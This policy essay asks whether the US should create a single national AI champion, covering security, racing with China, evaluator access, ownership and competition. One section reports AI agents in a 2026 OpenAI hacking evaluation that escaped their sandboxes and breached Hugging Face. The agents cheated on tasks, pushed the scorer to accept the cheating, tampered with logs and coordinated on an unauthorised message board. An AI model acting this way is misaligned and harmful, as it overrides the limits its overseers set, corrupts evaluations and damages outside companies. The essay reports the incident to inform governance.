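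But competitors can also share security work. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. The Task Force wants frontier companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a national programme to reach the same level through work on hardware, software, staff and buildings. Neither plan requires the companies to merge. Following a standard is much harder than writing one, though, and so far the Task Force has shown only that rivals will write one together.

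The need to serve customers may be the biggest obstacle to security. RAND found that nobody could protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. The Task Force's design therefore keeps weights in sealed enclaves, on a network with no outside connections. A private champion that sold AI to the public would have to keep some weights on machines that handle customers' requests, as OpenAI does now. A government project could avoid the problem by selling nothing. Separate companies could also avoid it for their newest unreleased models, though they would work more slowly. Under the draft standard, for example, they might be unable to train one model across several data centres.

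Not everyone RAND interviewed agreed that more security would help. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, a merger would mainly put the country's best AI work in one place for a foreign agency to steal.

### The odds with three targets and with one

As an illustration, if three companies each faced a 20 percent chance of theft over the next few years, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. By this measure, a single project would be safer if its own risk were below 49 percent.

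That looks like an easy target, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Chance of at least one theft from the three companies | Risk the single project must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 percent | 49 percent |
| A theft from the single project does twice as much harm | 49 percent | 24 percent |
| Government help halves each company's risk, to 10 percent | 27 percent | 27 percent |
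| All three share a weakness, so a thief robs all of them or none | 20 percent | 20 percent |

A theft from the single project could easily do more harm, because the project would combine the companies' chips and best methods and might have a much more advanced model. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a merger might also provoke more serious and earlier attempts at theft, before the project had finished its defences. If the project grew larger than the companies it replaced, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect.

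The calculation also depends on who the thief is. A criminal group that would settle for any dangerous model has three chances to get one. A state that wants only the best American model has to break into the company that owns it, so its chance in the example is 20 percent. A merger would lower that chance only if the new project were better protected than that company. Forethought concludes that centralizing is more likely to keep dangerous models from spreading widely than to stop China from stealing them, because China has great resources and centralizing would give it an even stronger motive. This seems right, and it weakens the argument for a merger as a defence against China.

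No one has a reliable figure to replace the 20 percent. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked permanently, and cited news reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak is known to have involved a foreign government. But a capable state might steal weights undetected, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that the companies are secure.

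A consortium's security would depend on what its members shared. If they trained models together at one guarded site, as Belfield proposes, the risk would be similar to a single company's, but the consortium would have to vet staff from several countries. If it sent copies of the weights to its members, each copy would be another target. In the example, a consortium that shared only security work would still have three targets and would try to reduce the risk to each. To match a single project with a 20 percent risk, it would have to bring each company's risk down to about 7 percent.

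### Would one project slow down?

A company that expects a rival to release a model first has a reason to cut its safety tests short. A single American project would mostly remove that pressure within the United States, although teams inside the project might still compete. According to Forethought, combining the companies' chips might also move the project further ahead of China, and it could use the extra time to pause when AI was about to surpass human abilities and safety work mattered most.

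Fewer projects might also mean fewer chances for someone to build a system that nobody can control. This holds only if the remaining project is at least as careful as the companies it replaced and does not run all the risky experiments they would have run.

The main reply is that China would respond, perhaps by merging its own AI companies, trying harder to steal American weights or blockading Taiwan to cut off TSMC's chips. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the American project. Suppose, hypothetically, that the United States is nine months ahead and a merger adds three months. If China's response then gains it six months, the United States would be only six months ahead, with less time to pause than without the merger. Forethought considers the overall effect unclear, but its best guess is that the race with China would intensify.

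The value of a pause also depends on how quickly others catch up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that continued through a sixteen-month pause, a follower could match the paused model with a quarter of the computing power. Progress might be slower if the leading American researchers had stopped too, but some would continue without them.

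China has already shown that it can partly make up for having fewer chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained models that were competitive with leading American ones on several benchmarks, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power. Its reported training cost of $5.6 million left out earlier research, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Those models date from around the start of 2025, so they do not show how far ahead American developers are now. Anyone who proposes a merger to make a pause possible needs a current estimate of that lead and should say how much of it they would give up.

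Politics might prevent a pause even if the lead were large, because leaders who had promised to beat China would struggle to ask for a delay, especially if they could not reveal the evidence for one. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless central project could damage national security more than the present system.

Competition can also encourage caution. Companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research partly to appear more responsible than their rivals. Forethought suggests that a central body could approve the training of any significantly more capable model, which would slow every company without merging them. The United States has no such body. If regulation fails to control the race between American companies, as Forethought accepts it may, a merger looks better.

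Forethought thinks centralizing would probably do more harm than good, but it is very uncertain. Its main reason is that a single project would concentrate power and make it easier for a small group to seize control of the country. Its researchers put the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, a lower estimate than many others in the field give. Someone who thought such a disaster much more likely could accept most of Forethought's analysis and still favour a single project, if they also believed it would be more careful.

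An international consortium might affect the race differently from a single American company. Belfield argues that a joint project with allies could be less adversarial than a purely national one, and he would eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how governments might develop AGI together, but describes most of the work as unfinished. If China stayed outside, it might see an allied consortium as a larger version of the American project. If China joined, both countries would have much less reason to race, but Chinese officials might gain lawful access to the weights and methods that American security measures are meant to keep from them.

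### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack into computers. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026), the tests used a set of tasks called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet.

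The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for other developers. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the main driver was a powerful research model it had never released. The agents had also compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems.

Outside investigators described a more elaborate effort than early news reports, which said that the models were trying to get the answer key to the test. In a summary of the investigators' findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board.

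Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. In August it admitted that the behaviour behind the attack had first appeared in May (CyberScoop, *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*). OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

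### Would a champion have prevented the attack?

OpenAI had about two months of warning, and a well-designed central project might have caught the problem in May. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes rules that would require staff to report a dangerous ability well before it was serious enough to stop work. She also suggests an emergency channel based on CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959 for urgent warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

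The isolation that protects weights from thieves would also have made it harder for the agents to escape. The network that Thiergart and colleagues propose would have no internet connection for an agent to find. Their first draft includes no measures specifically against misbehaving AI systems, but they expect many of the defences against foreign states to work against such systems too.

Congress could require every frontier developer to report escapes to an outside body and isolate its riskiest tests without a merger. A merger without those rules might change very little, because the attack began inside one company, during its own tests. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing and hacked companies, so a champion formed from the two developers would have started with staff and methods that had already failed to contain models at both.

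A champion might even do more of this kind of testing out of public view. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on the company's public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a way to detect the problem but was not using it in these tests. A project that kept its best models for internal or government use would need such safeguards for more of its work, and would have fewer customers to notice when something went wrong.

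After the attack, OpenAI said it would tighten its controls "at the cost of research velocity", which suggests some conflict between speed and safety but does not prove that pressure from rivals caused the original mistakes. Dierdre Mulligan, a Berkeley professor interviewed by Conger in *Autonomous Threat*, thought OpenAI had not built an adequate sandbox and questioned whether the test was worth the risk. A government project rushing to find out what its models could do to Chinese computers might have taken the same risk.

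People outside OpenAI did much to stop the attack and explain it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it by rebuilding the affected machines. It investigated with GLM, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, because the safeguards on commercial models usually blocked the questions it needed to ask. This is modest evidence for having several developers. GLM would still have existed if the United States had had a single champion, and OpenAI has since given Hugging Face special access to its own models for defensive work. But until then, Hugging Face needed a tool that the American companies did not control. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the attack proved that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His business depends on sharing models openly, but it had found the intrusion before OpenAI disclosed it.

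Independent experts also examined the attack, within limits that OpenAI set. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending a total of six days at OpenAI for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May. A champion could impose the same limits unless the law gave investigators the right to examine more.

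A consortium, unlike a single company, could require separate developers to tell one another about escapes. A warning from OpenAI in May might then have led others to check their own sandboxes, and their questions might have made OpenAI take the signs more seriously. Sharing accident reports also gives away less than sharing weights or training methods. The members would still need to build and run their tests separately, because if they all used the same sandbox, agents that escaped from one could escape from all of them.

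## Could ownership limits and a government seat keep an AI company answerable?

RCA's articles limited foreign shareholding and let a government representative attend board meetings, and a frontier developer could copy both safeguards. The shareholding limit would prevent a foreign takeover, but a foreign government has easier ways to influence an AI company than buying control of it. The government representative could do more if they can learn about problems that never reach the board.

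### Who owns the frontier developers?

Foreign investors own sizeable minority stakes in the leading American developers. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, reported owning about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, though later funding rounds changed every investor's share. MGX, an investment fund backed by Abu Dhabi, co-led OpenAI's funding round in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*. MGX has also invested in Anthropic, as have the state funds of Qatar and Singapore. Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's state investment fund, bought into xAI in February 2026.

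Outsiders cannot add up the total, because private companies do not publish lists of their shareholders. Stock market listings would reveal the largest holdings.

None of the known stakes is close to a majority. But RCA's rule limited foreigners to 20 percent of the stock in total, and SoftBank's reported stake would have used up more than half of that. A similar limit today could force a developer to give up some of its biggest investors. A cap on foreigners' votes would interfere less with fundraising, since they could still invest as much as they liked.

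### A voting cap in numbers

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares with one vote each. Foreigners own 350 of them, and the company's rules cap their combined votes at 200. Americans own the other 650.

| | No cap | Foreign votes capped at 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign share if everyone votes | 350 of 1,000, or 35 percent | 200 of 850, or 23.5 percent |
| American votes the foreigners need for a majority | 151 | 226 |
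| Foreign share if half the Americans' shares go unvoted | 350 of 675, or 52 percent | 200 of 525, or 38 percent |

The cap matters most when many Americans don't vote, because foreigners with 35 percent of the shares could otherwise choose the whole board by themselves. Under the cap, they would still need American allies. The cap is a little looser than it looks, because cutting the foreigners from 350 votes to 200 also shrinks the total from 1,000 to 850, which leaves them with more than a fifth. To hold them to a fifth of the votes cast, the company would have to cap them at 162.

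An ownership cap would add less protection at OpenAI and Anthropic than it did at RCA, because ordinary shareholders do not choose most of the directors. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust whose members own no Anthropic shares can elect most of Anthropic's.

### Influence without votes

If the largest foreign shareholder in the example also rented the company a third of its computing power, the directors would think hard before offending that shareholder, even if they were all American, because they could not quickly replace the machines.

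Something like this is already happening in the Gulf. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to use a large data-centre campus that the Emirati company G42, a founding partner of MGX, is building in Abu Dhabi. Humain had agreed to build a data centre for xAI in Saudi Arabia before it became a shareholder. A host government can cut off the power or send in inspectors even if it owns no shares, much as Britain could read telegrams on American-owned cables that landed on its soil. But the host governments also depend on the United States, because these sites need American chips and Washington decides whether to license their export.

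Investors can also bargain for information, such as regular briefings or an observer seat at board meetings, so even a shareholder with no votes could learn what a company plans to train next. An investor may have influence just because the company will want more money later. Amodei made this point in a leaked 2025 memo to Anthropic's staff, while arguing that the company should seek Gulf investment anyway.

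American law already allows the government to restrict some foreign investment in AI companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews deals that would give a foreigner control of an American business. Under a 2018 law it can also review smaller investments in companies with critical technology, if the investor gets a board or observer seat, confidential technical information or a say in important technical decisions. The committee can impose conditions, and the President can block or undo a deal. A foreign investor who takes shares but none of these rights usually escapes review, and so does a landlord who rents a developer a data centre abroad.

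The Pentagon has stricter rules for contractors that handle classified information. These companies must declare foreign shareholdings of 5 percent or more, and also foreign directors, debts, contracts and income, so the rules pick up some of the influence that a voting cap misses. If a foreign owner has real power over the contractor, the Pentagon can demand a special board:

- Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps some seats, but independent American directors with security clearances must outnumber its representatives.
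- Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands almost all its votes to cleared Americans and keeps a say only in a few matters, such as selling or dissolving the company.

The cleared directors have duties to the government as well as the company, and the contractor must report to the Pentagon's security agency every year. RCA's American directors had no such duties. But the rules exist to protect classified work, so they do not automatically cover a commercial model's weights, and a developer that does no classified work can avoid them.

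### What could a government seat do?

A seat is useful only if the person in it can see what is going wrong and either stop it or tell someone who can. Officials and companies have tried several versions.

| Arrangement | What it can see | What it can stop | Whom it tells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer without a vote (RCA, 1920) | Whatever managers bring to the board | Nothing | The Navy, with no duty to report |
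| Directors with a veto (Anglo-Persian, 1914) | Board and committee business | Any resolution | Their departments, but not Parliament |
| Golden share (U.S. Steel, 2025) | Requests for consent, and board business through one appointed director | A list of named decisions | The President |
| Evaluators with employee-like access (METR at Anthropic, 2026) | Most internal systems and staff | Nothing | The public, after redactions |
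| Evaluators with agreed tasks (OpenAI, 2026) | What each task requires | Nothing | OpenAI and, within limits, the public |

The usefulness of Bullard's seat on RCA's board depended on what managers chose to raise there. That would be a serious weakness in an AI company. OpenAI did not act on the first signs of its agents' escapes in May 2026, so an observer on its board might well have heard nothing until July.

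A director with a veto would have had the same difficulty, because boards don't vote on whether to let agents escape. A veto is better suited to planned decisions such as a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that can delay models, has something close to a veto. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that wants stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, welcomes this but complains that the public knows little about when or why the committee acted. The campaign also treats the Hugging Face attack as a warning sign that the nonprofit may not be supervising the company independently enough.

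The American government got a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. U.S. Steel needs the President's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, cut its promised investment, shift production abroad or close certain plants, among other things. The government can also appoint one director. The rights belong to Trump while he is in office and pass to the Treasury and Commerce Departments afterward.

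In September 2025, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop sending steel to its mill in Granite City, Illinois, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned its chief executive that Trump would use the share's veto. The government can therefore use such a share to respond quickly, even by only threatening a veto. But the dispute was about an Illinois mill and its jobs, and a president could use a similar share in an AI company for purposes just as unrelated to foreign control.

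A golden share in an AI company might require the holder's consent before the company sold itself, moved its model weights abroad or gave a foreign investor a board seat. Lawyers can define these rare events in advance. "Releasing a dangerous model" is much harder to define, and the holder would need technical staff to advise on it. A golden share also covers only decisions the company submits for approval, so it would not have revealed the escapes at OpenAI.

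### What became of the evaluator pledges?

Outside evaluators come closest to solving the problem of information. On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to give them the same kind of access to Anthropic that employees have, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators had little independence before these pledges. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested in June, that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

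#### Anthropic

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, was awkward because the two already ran a joint business group and Anthropic said it would pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had signed an open letter against this sort of commercial tie. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a reason to keep a business partner happy.

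The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. METR accepts donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

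METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier.

An earlier project suggests what deep access can achieve. Under an agreement that predates the pledge, METR spent about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely because AI was helping with the research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the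 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Bullard is not known to have said anything like this about RCA in public. Readers have to take much of it on trust, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for speeding up.

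McCandlish's argument is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a government inspector with a security clearance. The reported terms do not give officials a right to see what METR saw.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lays down protocols for settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results. Each evaluator has a limited task:

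- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses its right to explain publicly what it could not examine.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.
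- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These organisations are credible and can do useful work, and OpenAI let them in voluntarily. But thezvi argues convincingly in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company has not kept Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. Transluce cannot report publicly on models that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind of model that led the attack on Hugging Face. METR had proposed a broader survey that would have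 included internal incidents. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

OpenAI's treatment of its staff may matter as much as the written terms. In October it dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, an evaluator who relies on interviews will learn less if employees think they could lose their jobs for talking.

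Even with full access, evaluators would have trouble predicting a model's behavior. Researchers told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that test results are often a poor guide to how a model will behave elsewhere. The uncertainty grows when many agents work together, as they did at Hugging Face. Evaluators may therefore be more reliable at finding out whether a company ignored a warning than at predicting what its next model will do. Unfortunately, OpenAI's four evaluators have not been asked to check for ignored warnings.

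The companies chose the evaluators, who have no power to stop anything, so some protection has to come from people the companies did not choose. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". California has not yet proved this, but it did not need OpenAI's permission to sue.

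### When the state owns what it regulates

A government that owned shares in AI companies would be a different kind of insider. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge has warned that such a government may hesitate to enforce safety rules that would lower the shares' value, NDTV Profit reports. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, adds that the state is also a customer and a competition authority. A company might give up a small stake because strict regulation would cost it more.

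A 5 percent stake creates only a modest direct financial temptation. If a new safety rule cut the value of a $1.25 trillion OpenAI by a tenth, the public fund would lose about $6 billion, less than a thousandth of what the federal government spends in a year. Under Senator Sanders's plan for a $7 trillion fund, a similar fall across the industry would cost the fund $700 billion, and voters might notice smaller dividends.

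Even a small government stake could matter politically, because a president who had promised citizens a share of AI profits would not want to explain why the shares had collapsed. A government that owned part of a failing AI company would have another reason to save it with public money, a danger that The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* compares to the bank rescues of 2008.

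A government might also use its stake against a company's rivals or critics. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute objects that government stakes let Washington pick winners. In NDTV Profit, Vinay Sarawagi, an executive at the Indian broadcaster NDTV, argues that a stake would give Washington a financial reason to use export controls more aggressively in markets such as India. The government can already misuse these controls without owning shares, so barring it from ownership would remove only part of the danger.

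Officials have not kept the roles of investor and regulator separate so far. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counted 30 announced federal investments worth $26.7 billion. The Commerce Department was involved in 17, more than any other agency. The department had just ordered Anthropic to restrict its two best models. If the department also held shares in OpenAI, Anthropic could reasonably ask whether the next order was about security or about helping a competitor.

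#### Can rules keep the roles apart?

One proposed remedy is to give the state shares without votes. Kalash would cap or suspend the government's votes and either avoid board seats or give them to independent trustees with a narrow financial role. Officials then could not use the shares to direct a model's output. But the government would still gain when the share price rises, so this does little to discourage lenient regulation. It also conflicts with Sanders's aim of using shares to let the public block harmful decisions.

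Kalash would also put the shares in a separate fund, outside any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI. This would take them away from the Commerce Department and the Pentagon. If the fund owned the same percentage of every leading developer, it would have little reason to favour one over another, which is an argument against accepting shares from OpenAI alone. The fund would still benefit if the government was lenient with the whole industry. The President could also pressure the fund's managers unless the law gave them fixed terms and limited his power to dismiss them.

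Statutory duties would address lenient regulation more directly. Kalash wants a firm rule that public ownership brings no exemption from antitrust, liability or safety law, and no promise of a rescue. Where the state helps a company with computing power or contracts, he wants it to ask for more than shares, including a guarantee that critical public services will keep running and copies of safety documents held by a third party. That guarantee would address the Pentagon's fear of software that stops in the middle of an operation.

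A law could also settle the evaluators' access. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy discuss Demis Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded standards body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. They compare companies that pay for their own evaluations to the banks that paid for misleading credit ratings before 2008. They would use multi-year agreements to tie funding to access, including access to unreleased models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The results would be separated into public ratings, confidential findings for the company and classified details for cleared officials. This would provide a way to report the evidence METR had to leave out, though Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies.

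Congress would still need to know whether officials were using these powers properly. When it let the Treasury buy into banks and other companies in 2008, it created a special inspector general who had to report every quarter. A similar law for AI could require the fund to publish its holdings and all its votes, and require departments to tell Congress whenever they used a veto or asked a company to delay a model. Classified details could go to the intelligence committees. British ministers had no such duty, so they could refuse to tell Parliament what their directors at Anglo-Persian had reported. The Commerce Department has been able to stay silent about its order to Anthropic for much the same reason.

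## What would a champion do to competition among AI developers?

Customers can hold an AI company to account by switching to a competitor, as long as one exists. In 2026, several American companies sold models of similar ability, so customers had alternatives. A champion would remove some or all of those alternatives.

### How contested is the lead?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into one index of what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then became the first of 17 models to take the lead between February 2024 and June 2026. Those models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

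The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. That exaggerates the turnover between companies, because OpenAI often replaced one of its own models in first place. Its o1-mini and then o1 led for a combined 194 days from September 2024. Judging by the scores Epoch lists, OpenAI also led for nearly all of the period from August 2025 to June 2026, apart from about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Some of the changes were also tiny. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by half a point, although each score's uncertainty range is nine or ten points wide.

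The order of the models can change after the scores are published. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Epoch had put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch recalculates its scores from time to time, and a later version has GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead. An official using this index to pick a champion could have chosen either company, depending on when they looked. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs another index, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third in September.

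The Navy had an easier choice in 1919 than a government choosing an AI company would have, because General Electric's alternator was clearly the best and kept its lead for about seven years. The nearest equivalent in AI is GPT-4, which led for a year. An official who chose OpenAI in 2023 would have done quite well, since it was still one of the two leading companies three years later. But OpenAI had to keep up with Anthropic and Google, and nobody knows how fast it would have improved, or what it would have charged, without them. RCA's record isn't encouraging, because it often sold outdated radios while small companies sold newer ones.

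### Is the field shrinking anyway?

A supporter of a champion could reply that this competition will not last. Only a few companies in the world can pay for large-scale computing infrastructure, as Sitaraman and Pascal point out in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, the largest public offering in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A new developer would find it very hard to raise that much.

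The leading companies are also less independent than they look. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article critical of cooperation between developers, reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI and that Amazon has a valuable stake in Anthropic.

Going from three companies to one is a much bigger loss to customers than going from six to three, because it leaves them no alternative. This weakens the argument that if the market is going to shrink to two or three companies, the government might as well supervise one of them properly. The field just behind the leaders is also more crowded. Every model that has led Epoch's index since 2023 was American, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a shorter lag for the best open-weight models, which anyone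 can download. Many customers don't need the best model and could use one of these.

Politics may limit that option before cost does. The coding company Cursor built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that Cursor has since told two committees of the House of Representatives it will look into phasing out Chinese models. The committees found that the United States has no open model that competes on price and performance. An American champion would therefore have more power over its customers if the government discouraged them from using Chinese models.

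### Does AI have a patent stalemate?

RCA's patent pool had a good justification at the start, because nobody could lawfully build a modern radio system alone. AI developers face no obvious equivalent of that legal barrier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all built leading models while competing, and other developers have followed within months. This would have been unlikely if one of them held a patent the others needed.

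The companies try to stop rivals from learning from their models. OpenAI's terms of service forbid distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Elon Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that his company xAI had done this with OpenAI's models. Such a rule can slow a rival that wants a shortcut, but it does not prevent anyone from training a model in the ordinary way.

Developers might still need to share some resources. Computing power is the most expensive, and a smaller company may be unable to get enough of it. The government could help by building a shared facility, without merging the companies that use it. The House committees recommended something similar, a national programme for open-weight models with government computing power and shared evaluation tools. They also wanted the programme to have lawful access to advanced American models for training. That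 would work rather like a compulsory patent licence, so the developers would probably want to be paid.

Safety research is a stronger reason for a consortium. A better way to keep agents inside their test environment would help every developer, and Sematech's members showed that rivals can share research and still compete for customers. Developers could also share warnings about attacks and about agents that escape.

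Shared standards are riskier, because a company that helps write a safety test may be able to make it harder for competitors to pass. They can also discourage companies from exceeding them. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* gives the example of European carmakers, which worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to go beyond what the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

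### How OpenAI nearly cut off Cursor

Cursor makes a programming tool that lets users choose among models from several developers. In April 2026 it formed a partnership with SpaceX, which gained an option to buy the company for $60 billion. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, access to SpaceX's computing power was central to the deal. SpaceX completed the purchase in August, so a competitor of OpenAI now owned a company that had been OpenAI's customer for nearly four years.

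On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed doing so on 12 November. It would not supply new models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, citing Musk's admission about distillation and an earlier breach of contract by Twitter, now part of SpaceX.

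These were reasonable grounds for concern, but OpenAI also had a commercial interest because it sells its own coding agent, Codex. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* reports that OpenAI recommended that Cursor's users install the Codex extension. Users could also keep OpenAI's models for some tasks by buying access directly from OpenAI, but this would not work with features such as autocomplete.

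The deadline posed little threat to Cursor. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI accounted for only about 5 percent of Cursor's business (news reports differ on whether he meant customers or traffic). Anthropic promised more computing power for its models in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

OpenAI eventually dropped its plan to cut off Cursor's access. It extended the access past 12 November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, will get the GPT-6 models, including Astra. SpaceX accepted stronger limits on its use of the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the price.

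RCA's refusal to sell tubes to shipowners who used other companies' equipment looks similar at first, because in both cases the supplier of an important component also competed with some of the people who needed it.

| | RCA's tubes, 1920–22 | OpenAI's models in Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Other lawful suppliers | None at first | Anthropic, SpaceX and others |
| What customers could do instead | Take RCA's equipment or maintenance service, or go without | Switch models, or buy from OpenAI directly |
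| How long the restriction lasted | Almost two years, before RCA partly relaxed it | Existing models stayed available; the ban on new ones lasted about three months at most |

The comparison fails because Cursor had other suppliers. Anthropic had a good reason to supply Cursor when OpenAI threatened to withdraw, and OpenAI had less to gain from withdrawing if its rivals would take its customers. If OpenAI and Anthropic had merged into one national champion, the same notice would have covered both companies' models, and Cursor would have been much closer to the position of a shipowner in 1920.

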